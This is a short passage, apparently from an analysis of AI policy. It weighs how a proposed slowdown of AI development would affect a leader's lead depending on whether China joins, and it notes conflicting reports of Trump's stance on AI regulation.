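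The effect of a slowdown depends on who takes part. If every developer worked at half speed, a rival three months behind would need six months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader would have longer to test its system and negotiate. If only American companies slowed down, their lead would shrink and any deadline for using it would come sooner. Amodei's proposal would therefore reduce the pressure to act early only if China joined in. The American position on a joint slowdown is unclear. Mint relays a report that Trump said he and Xi both want regulations, while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".
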